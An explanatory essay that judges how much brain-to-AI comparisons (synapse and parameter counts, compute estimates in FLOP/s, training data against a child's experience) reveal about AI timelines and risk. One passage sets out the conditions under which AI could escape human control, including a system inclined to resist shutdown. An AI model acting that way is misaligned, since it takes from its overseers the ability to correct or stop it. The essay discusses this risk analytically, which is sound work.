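# How Reliable Brain-to-Model Comparisons Are as Evidence About AI Risk

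## What is being compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Brain-to-model comparisons compare a quantity from the human brain with one from an artificial intelligence (AI) model to judge how close AI is to human ability. The quantity may be a number of connections, a rate of computation, a pattern of internal activity or a score on a task. Both people who fear AI and people who think that fear is premature use such comparisons. Experts with similar backgrounds can disagree widely about how close AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the networks that modern AI grew out of. Hinton said in a television interview, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), that in five years AI might well reason better than people do. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported LeCun's view that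 machine intelligence rivaling that of humans is still a long way off.

### Brains and models

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's axon, a tail-like projection whose branches form synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. When the spike reaches a synapse, the first neuron can release chemicals that make the second more or less likely to spike. Synapses change with experience, which is one way brains learn. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker then known as Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, but stresses that the science is far from settled.

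Artificial neural networks began as a drastic simplification of this picture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that one could treat each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Modern networks keep the connected units but drop the on/off rule. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one further number (the bias), and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning any negative result into zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and 2, its weights are 0.8 and −0.1, and its bias is 0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The rule leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit's activation for that input is 0.3.

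The weights and biases are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People often liken a parameter to the strength of a synapse, and the comparison has some merit, since both govern how much one unit affects the next. An activation is a looser match for a spike, because it is a single number computed afresh for each input, whereas a neuron fires at particular moments and its timing may matter.

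During training, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the main training stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, also called "inference", means giving it an input and computing an output, normally with the parameters fixed.

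Both quantities are usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, so the small unit above took four, two multiplications and two additions. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. The speed needed to run the model is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Confusing the total with the rate is one of the most common mistakes in this subject. The distinction matters because training involves running the model a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith notes. A computer that could comfortably play one game with the finished program might be far too slow to train it.

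### The four comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the number of synapses in a brain and the number of parameters in a model. In 2023, Hinton put these at about 100 trillion connections for the brain and about a trillion for the biggest chatbots. Someone who thinks AI is far off could conclude that models are a hundred times too small. Hinton drew the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the chatbot "knows far more than you do", so it probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. The two arguments use the same ratio but differ over how much each connection contributes.

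A second approach estimates how much computing speed would be enough to do what the brain does, then compares that with available machines. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, within a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could reach 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17. On those numbers, hardware capable of human-level performance across all the cognitive tasks a brain can do already existed in 2020, and some might argue from this that AI is close. On the other side, a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the thousands of watts that large language models need. This difference matters a good deal for electricity costs, but much less for what a model can do.

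Researchers can also compare internal activity by showing the same pictures to an animal or a person and to a network, then measuring how well the network's activations predict the recorded brain activity. By 2020, networks trained to classify images were among the best available predictors of activity in the visual cortex, the region that begins to process signals from the eyes. Some people who argue that AI is close take this as a sign that training finds the brain's own solutions. But Carlsmith also reports that these networks generalise very differently from people, grouping images that no person would put in one category and separating images that any person would match. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* raises a different objection, that a brain stays active after a conversation ends, while ChatGPT stops and does nothing until it receives more input.

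The remaining comparison gives people and models the same work, without examining how either does it internally. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. They also list tasks that leading systems of the time did badly, including counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. They call this profile "jagged", and either side of the argument can pick examples from it. Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. In the same survey, which covers evidence from before December 2025, they report that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, while a year earlier the limit was tasks that take less than ten minutes.

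### The risks in question

Most people who compare brains with AI models want to know how worried to be about AI, and about two dangers in particular. One is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. The other is serious misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

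The survey lists three conditions for loss of control. A system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access to do harm, such as a cloud-computing platform or a power grid. A comparison with the brain bears at most on capability. A synapse count is not evidence about whether a system would resist shutdown or who would give it access to a data centre. So "near human-level" matters to AI risk mainly as a claim about when dangerous abilities will arrive. The timing matters because Bengio and colleagues think that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial advance preparation.

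The phrase "human-level" also means little unless the writer specifies the tasks. A model can be dangerous because of what it can do in a narrow range of tasks, even if people still easily outperform it in many others. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although no general-purpose system could yet do housework. Even a sound argument that AI is far from human-level across everything people do therefore does not show how far it is from being able to help with a particular harm.

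### When a fact should change someone's mind

Many of the facts in this debate are impressive, and being impressive is not the same as being evidence. The tool for telling them apart is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the observation,

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

new odds of H = old odds of H × likelihood ratio

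Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from population statistics. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying during the year. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, compared with only about 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the odds of death about tenfold, and the probability to 8.2%.

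In 2022, engineers in China described *BaGuaLu*, a system for training very large models on a Sunway supercomputer. According to their abstract, it can train models with 174 trillion parameters, a number that "rivals the number of synapses in a human brain". The South China Morning Post reported that the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". The technology site The Decoder more soberly reported that the team had trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters in an initial test and had shown that the framework made the larger sizes possible.

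Let H be the claim that within ten years AI will do any job a person can do at a computer, and let E be the engineers' demonstration. E depends on memory, the number of processors, and clever software for spreading a model across them, all of which could exist whether or not H is true. Perhaps E is slightly more likely if H is true, since fast progress in hardware would help both. As an illustration, E might have a probability of 60% if H is true and 57% if H is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.57, or about 1.05. Someone who began by giving H a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, would end with odds of 0.263, or a probability of 20.8%. The change is less than one percentage point, and nobody's estimate of H is that precise.

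The percentages are invented and can be disputed, but a critic who wanted a ratio far from 1 would need some reason to think the demonstration would have failed if H were false. The match between 174 trillion parameters and the number of synapses is not such a reason. The newspaper described a model with the sophistication of a human brain. Such a model would be very strong evidence for H, but the engineers had not shown that theirs was one.

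The same test applies to facts that make AI look distant. ChatGPT falls idle between conversations because its designers built it to wait for a message. They could have built it that way whether or not AI is about to match people at computer work, so the likelihood ratio for H is also close to 1. The ratio may be higher for another claim, such as one about whether ChatGPT has experiences. A likelihood ratio always relates one observation to one claim, and much confusion comes from using a fact that is strong evidence about one claim as evidence about another.

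### Questions to put to any comparison

Working out an exact ratio is rarely possible. Four questions usually show whether it could be far from 1.

1. What did someone actually count? The familiar figure of 10^14 synapses in the brain is a good example. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found counts of about 1.4 × 10^14 for the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, and no convincing estimates of synaptic density outside the cerebral cortex. The usual total seems to rest on an assumption that the neocortex holds the great bulk of them. Counting neurons gives a different picture again. According to *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), some 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons sit in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head.

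2. By which convention did the count become a comparison? Treating one synapse as one parameter is a convention, and nobody has measured it. The same goes for computation. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, and that choice alone can move the result by a factor of 100.

3. Is the number a bound or an estimate? Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge and the only existing one contains 100,000 bricks. The town now knows that 100,000 bricks are enough. It does not know that 80,000 would be too few. In the same way, a figure for the computation that would suffice to match the brain puts a ceiling on the minimum requirement, and a model that runs on less may still do the job. Arguments that AI must be far off because models are smaller than brains often treat the ceiling as if it were the floor. And if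 the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no answer until the asker explains what the number is for.

4. What must one add to reach the conclusion? Carlsmith is blunt about this: even if the best guesses are right, they do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will come soon, because someone still has to create the software, and training it may take far more computation and data than running it. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* makes a related point about size, that one cannot directly compare neuron counts with models until the models perform all the tasks that animals do. A conclusion about danger needs further premises still, about what the system would tend to do and what people would let it reach.

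## Comparing synapses with parameters, and a lifetime's experience with training data

A model's parameter count is exact, because anyone with the model's files can count the parameters in them. If each of 10,000 units in one layer feeds each of 10,000 units in the next, there are 100 million weights and 10,000 biases, and the total is the sum over all the layers. Nobody has counted a human brain's synapses this way. The range of 10^14 to 10^15 comes from multiplying roughly 10^11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

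### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its wide use suggests. To estimate the number, researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, stir the loose cell nuclei into an even suspension, count the nuclei in small samples and check what fraction contain a protein typical of neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of eight carnivore species, describes the procedure. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the human figure to the brains of four men, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for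 the difference between the two averages.

An error of 20 or 30 billion neurons hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because it is small relative to the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses.

For models, it is unclear which parameters to count. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small routing network selects only a few of these blocks. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, but only about 32 billion are used to process any one token. The total indicates how much the model can store, while the active number is a better guide to how much computation it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so figures for those are guesses. Stellar Moments, summarising a lecture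 by Hinton, puts GPT-5 at about 1% of the human brain's number of connections, which would be about a trillion.

### One brain, one model, many ratios

The familiar 100-to-1 lead for the brain comes from counting synapses against parameters, which assumes that a synapse and a parameter store the same amount of information. Neuroscientists have tried to measure how much a synapse stores.

The best-known attempt is *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals, followed by the same responses, so they should be equally strong if experience sets synaptic strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs from three rats, all in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They used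 the volume of the spine head, the tiny bulb on the receiving neuron where the synapse sits, as a proxy for strength. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean, while volume varied by a factor of 60 between the smallest and largest spine heads.

The remaining step is to ask how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range:

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

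The value of 1.015 reflects a choice about how much neighbouring sizes may overlap, and corresponds to telling two neighbours apart 69% of the time. Identifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or about 4.7 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Raising the threshold from 69% to 76% reduces the result to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, re-examined the same patch of hippocampus with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads into non-overlapping bins and found 24 sizes, give or take about five. If all 24 were equally common, each synapse would store 4.59 bits. Because some are more common than others, the measured figure is 4.1 bits, with a standard error of about 0.4. The 2015 figure therefore holds up fairly well for that region, but it does not apply to the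 rest of the brain. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat et al., 2022) reports only 5 sizes, or about 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Within half an hour of inducing long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, the researchers found 10 sizes there, or about 3 bits.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. These figures give the following ratios for a model with 10^12 parameters, of which 3.2 × 10^10 are active.

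| What is counted | Brain's lead |
|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses against all parameters | 100 to 1 |
| 10^15 synapses against all parameters | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10^14 synapses against active parameters only | about 3,100 to 1 |
| Bits, with 4.7 per synapse and 16 per parameter | about 29 to 1 |
| Bits, with 4.1 per synapse and 16 per parameter | about 26 to 1 |
| Bits, with 2 per synapse and 16 per parameter | 12.5 to 1 |
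| Bits, with 4.7 per synapse and 4 per parameter | about 118 to 1 |
| Bits in the neocortex only (1.4 × 10^14 synapses), with 4.7 and 16 | about 41 to 1 |

The brain leads on every line, by ratios ranging from 12.5 to 1 to 3,100 to 1, but some of these comparisons are easier to defend than others. Counting only active parameters is fair only if one also counts only active synapses, and a neuron that fires less than once a second leaves its synapses idle most of the time. The comparison in bits is also questionable, because the 16 bits per parameter describe a file format, while the 4.7 bits per synapse describe how precisely a synapse seems to hold its strength. Developers often compress finished models to 4 bits per parameter with little loss of performance, which suggests that many of the 16 bits are unnecessary. At 4 bits per parameter, the brain's lead in bits is larger than its lead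 in number of connections.

The cortex line is also odd. Leaving out most of the brain's neurons should lower the ratio of synapses to parameters, but the ratio rises from 29 to 41 because the published count for the neocortex is higher than the round 10^14 that people quote for the whole brain. Assuming instead that synapses are spread evenly among neurons would give the cortex 19% of 10^14 and reduce the ratio to less than 6 to 1. That assumption sounds reasonable but is almost certainly wrong, since most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs each.

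These lines leave out several factors. A brain can also store information in its choice of where to grow a new synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a theoretical paper, puts the upper limit on this storage at the logarithm of the number of possible targets. With 1,000 candidates that would be about 10 bits, twice what the synapse's strength holds. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that, in a simple model of memory, a group of synapses can hold more information than its members do separately. Bartol and colleagues calculate that, because synapses often fail to pass on a spike, achieving the precision they measured requires averaging over several minutes of activity, whereas a computer reads a parameter exactly every time.

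### Do the counts track ability?

The choice of convention would perhaps matter less if some count reliably correlated with ability in animals, because comparisons with models could then at least use that count. The most natural candidate was the total number of neurons. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports the suggestion that human cognitive abilities might simply reflect having the most neurons.

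*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons. It had about three times the mass of a human brain and three times as many neurons, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex had twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16.3 billion in a person. The paper takes this as support for the view that superior cognition goes with the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

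That may be right, but before they had the elephant data, they had proposed that the best guide was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, the elephant has three times as many as we do. Dropping the cerebellum was a sensible response to the new data, but because the rule was changed to fit the elephant, the elephant can't count as a test of it. The revised rule soon had trouble with the long-finned pilot whale. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that its neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number. One can reply that pilot whales are more intelligent than we know, or that their neurons do less, but anyone who gives either reply concedes that the count is not enough by itself.

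The same puzzle arises in the human brain, which has about 80% of its neurons in the cerebellum. The cerebellum does more than coordinate movement and has loops connecting it to the whole cortex, but nobody thinks that 80% of human thought happens there. The number of cortical neurons also varies between people, by 100% or more in three studies described in the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

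All these brains consist of broadly similar cells, wired by broadly similar rules. If counts rank them badly, there is little reason to trust a count that compares a brain with a program. The comparison is harder still because a single neuron may be able to compute far more than one unit in a model.

### Hinton's argument from the same numbers

In the CBS interview, part of which Digital Scholarship reproduces, Hinton was less concerned with whether models are big enough than with how they know so much when they are so small. The argument has four steps:

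1. The biggest chatbots have about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.
2. A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than any one person.
3. So a chatbot holds much more knowledge per connection.
4. The likely reason is that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

Fortune (2023) reported an earlier interview in which Hinton said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. If that means 100 times as much knowledge, stored in a hundredth as many connections, each connection would hold 10,000 times as much as a synapse.

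The argument is strong even if the count is inaccurate, because the chatbot would still be well ahead if the ratio were 29 or 12.5 instead of 100. It also gives a reason to reject the claim that models are a hundred times too small. A trillion parameters may be too few for some tasks, but they can evidently hold more facts about law, medicine and chemistry than a person can.

The weak point of the second premise is what it counts as knowledge. A person's synapses store how to walk on ice, how a sister's voice sounds through a wall, and where the light switch is in a dark kitchen. Exams test very little of this kind of knowledge, yet it may take up most of the brain's storage. At a panel that CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, organised in the same month as the broadcast, Pietro Perona of Caltech argued that at least some of what we know how to do has to come from having a body. As an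 example, Perona said that a phone app could identify about 100,000 species of plants and animals, but no machine came close to "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the result. The example is dated now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but the point about what a brain stores doesn't depend on it. Nobody knows how many bits of the brain's storage are available for the kind of knowledge that chatbots have.

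Storing more knowledge per connection also does not necessarily mean having a better learning method, because a learner can store more in each connection by training on more data. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion. On a standard multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama scored about 66% and GPT-3 about 44%. Both used the same basic learning algorithm. Engineers had improved many details, including the choice of text, but the largest difference is that the smaller model was trained on fifty times as much text.

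Hinton acknowledged on StarTalk in February 2026 that we do not know how a brain gets the information about whether to strengthen or weaken a connection (transcript from The Singju Post, 2026). We do know how digital models get it, because engineers wrote the procedure. This gap makes it harder to say which learning method is better. The fourth premise compares a known method with an unknown one, based only on what each produced after very different amounts of training.

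### How much each learner has seen

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, has an upper limit of 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 13. Kimi K2 therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. At the same rate, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear that many. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) gives a lower figure, thousands of times, which fits models trained on about a trillion tokens.

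Comparing experience with the number of connections suggests that brains and models face opposite problems. Hinton made this comparison in a conversation that AIhub published. If each fixation of the eyes counts as one training example, a person gets perhaps 5 to 10 billion examples in a lifetime, so a brain with 10^14 synapses has at least 10,000 synapses for every example. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens for every parameter. A fixation takes in far more information than a token, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable, but the direction is clear enough. The brain has many connections and little experience, while the model has to fit an enormous amount of text into comparatively few parameters. The model learns more per connection and the child learns more per word, so each may be good at its own problem, and "better at learning" would then have no single meaning.

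Hinton thinks the child's advantage is smaller than it looks. At the MIT panel, he said people used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from the same small amount of data. If one instead gives a new task to a trained large language model, he said, "there's not nearly so much difference". Like the trained model, the undergraduate starts with many expectations, which come from earlier life and from evolution.

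This is a good reply to the claim that neural networks cannot learn from a few examples. It is a weaker reply to the comparison of total experience, because the model got its expectations from those trillions of tokens. The main question is how much a child gets from evolution. Evolution can supply few, if any, finished connection strengths, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or at most 6 billion bits, and 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would need nearly 80,000 times as many. Evolution could still supply rules of wiring and learning that make certain things very easy to learn.

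LeCun objects to the comparison from another side. Words, he points out, are a small part of what a child takes in. In a post in 2024 he estimated that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^15 bytes

LeCun estimated a large language model's training data at 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this estimate, the child has received about 50 times more data than the model, although the model has received far more words. He concludes that training on text alone will not produce machines that match people's general competence, including their understanding of the physical world.

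LeCun's argument depends mostly on counting every byte from the eye as equal to a byte of text. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes and learns almost nothing from them. If only one byte in a hundred brought anything new, the child's total would fall to about 10^13, and the model would be ahead again. LeCun replies that the repetition is useful, since a learner needs regularities in order to learn to predict. That may well be so, but the byte count then measures the opportunity to learn, not what anyone has learned. Children who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data LeCun counts and still grow up to talk, reason and do mathematics, which suggests that those abilities do not require the optic nerve's 10^15 bytes. The argument is much stronger for physical skills such as catching a ball or loading a dishwasher. Developers have also begun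 training models on images and video, and an argument about text alone does not apply to those models.

### Opposite conclusions from one ratio

Hinton has drawn both conclusions from the synapse count. In an interview from the time of GPT-3, quoted on downes.ca, he called GPT-3 a thousand times smaller than the brain and said that AI needed "a massive increase in scale". By 2023 he was treating the shortfall as evidence that models learn better than we do. At the MIT panel he described them as "a bit smaller than what we've got, but not that much smaller", although the difference was a factor of 100. The models had grown perhaps sixfold since the earlier interview, but the bigger change was in what they could do.

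Hinton's argument depends almost entirely on GPT-4's performance. If GPT-4 had been a poor chatbot with a trillion parameters, the same ratio of parameters to synapses would have seemed to confirm that it was too small. TIME wrote in 2023 that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, and that Hinton worried about what might happen once they reached the size of a human brain. If the later figure of 1% for GPT-5 is about right, models made much of their progress in reasoning and programming over the next two years without getting noticeably closer to that size, so someone watching the ratio for a warning would have missed that progress.

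Using synapse and parameter counts to argue that AI is far from matching people at, say, all work done on a computer requires assuming that the number of connections limits models at that work, and that more data or better training cannot make up the difference. The comparison of Llama with GPT-3 is direct evidence against the second assumption. Arguing from training data requires assuming instead that developers will run out of useful data or computing power before their inefficient learners match people. This is a serious possibility, but the number of words a child hears doesn't help us judge it. It would help to know how much useful data remains and how fast models still improve with more.

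Those who argue that AI is close have to assume that the knowledge chatbots excel at is a fair sample of what the work requires. They also have to assume that a learner that is efficient per connection will keep improving as it gets more connections. If a trillion parameters already hold so much, ten trillion might hold much more. That is a reasonable guess, and developers can test it by building the larger model, without any reference to the brain.

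Suzuki and Sugawara describe a similar dispute among linguists. Some dismiss language models because they learn from far more text than any child gets, while others think the models' success makes traditional theories of grammar unnecessary. In an interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton takes a position near the second, saying that models start with no innate knowledge of language and end up knowing grammar extremely well. Suzuki and Sugawara answer that a model can show how something could happen without showing how it happens in people. A machine that masters grammar from trillions of words is evidence that a learner without built-in grammar can do so given enough text, but it doesn't explain how a child manages with far less. For someone worried about what AI systems will be able to do, it usually matters only whether a machine can learn a skill, because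 a system that needed a million years' worth of reading to learn how to break into computer networks would be no less able to do so afterwards.

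## Estimating the brain's computation in FLOP/s

A synapse count doesn't measure how often each synapse is active. To account for this, researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of making this estimate. The computer must be able to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. Only its inputs and outputs matter, so it need not be conscious or work anything like a brain.

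### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which starts from the cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation starts from the familiar 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and takes two steps:

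10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The average spike rate is lower than many people expect. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used an average of around 100. But Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recorded rates are probably too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Even so, the experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes a second, and at 10 the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

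The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, and if it does, it changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which takes one addition to compute. The high figure of 100 leaves room for complications. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one of Carlsmith's sources allows 40 FLOP for this.

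The brain also needs computation to determine when each neuron fires and to learn. For firing, Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed a model of the neuron one thinks necessary, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. For learning, he adds 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. Carlsmith did not derive these estimates independently, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it may look. He started from 1 FLOP per spike and then considered what an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little, mainly because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes.

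The decision to count spikes probably affects the estimate more than any other choice. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With an update every millisecond, the same 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith prefers to count spikes because, in the simple picture, a synapse that receives no spike has nothing to compute.

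The method could also give far too high a number. Carlsmith tries it on a machine whose speed we know, the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The method would overestimate the brain's computation in the same way if large groups of neurons jointly did a job that could be done with much less arithmetic. Some evidence suggests that they do, because activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions. Carlsmith is more convinced by the arguments that matching the brain takes less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s than by the arguments that it takes more.

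### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting on an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so:

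10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts that Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

Carlsmith tries several more ways to scale from the retina to the brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Which basis is right is hard to know because the retina is unusual tissue. It has to fit inside the eye, is densely packed and specialised, and probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain.

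The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output spikes, and estimates based on these networks are much higher than Moravec's. Carlsmith gets about 10^13 FLOP/s for a whole retina from a network trained on salamander cells and 10^14 from one trained on primate cells. Scaling these estimates up as Moravec did gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

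These higher figures depend on fairly arbitrary choices. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s, nearly all of it in early layers that every predicted cell shares. A typical experiment predicts 5 to 15 cells, or about 2 billion FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith instead supposes that 2,500 cells could share the network, which lowers the figure to about 10 million per cell. Using 2 billion would raise the estimate for the whole brain 200-fold. No one has shown that networks this large are necessary, either.

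For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with something like human accuracy. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second. To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person, and what share of the brain does this kind of work. His middle estimate multiplies the network's computation by 100 and assumes that the work takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which in turn has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons:

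10^9 FLOP × 10 images per second × 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is close to the range that counting spikes gives, but Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up", and a calculation with two such adjustable inputs can match almost any range. The result also depends on the choice of task, since a leading network for locating several objects in a picture used about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith also doubts that the share of the brain is a meaningful quantity, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. He treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low, a judgment that seems about right.

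### A limit from the brain's energy

The brain's 20 watts amount to 20 joules a second, and physics limits what any computer can do with that. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of energy into the surroundings:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, this minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

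Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the answer, the inputs can't be recovered, because 6 and 2 also add up to 8. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature could therefore do about 10^21 such operations a second. With the usual designs for digital multiplication, which erase about 500 bits per multiplication, it could do only about 10^19.

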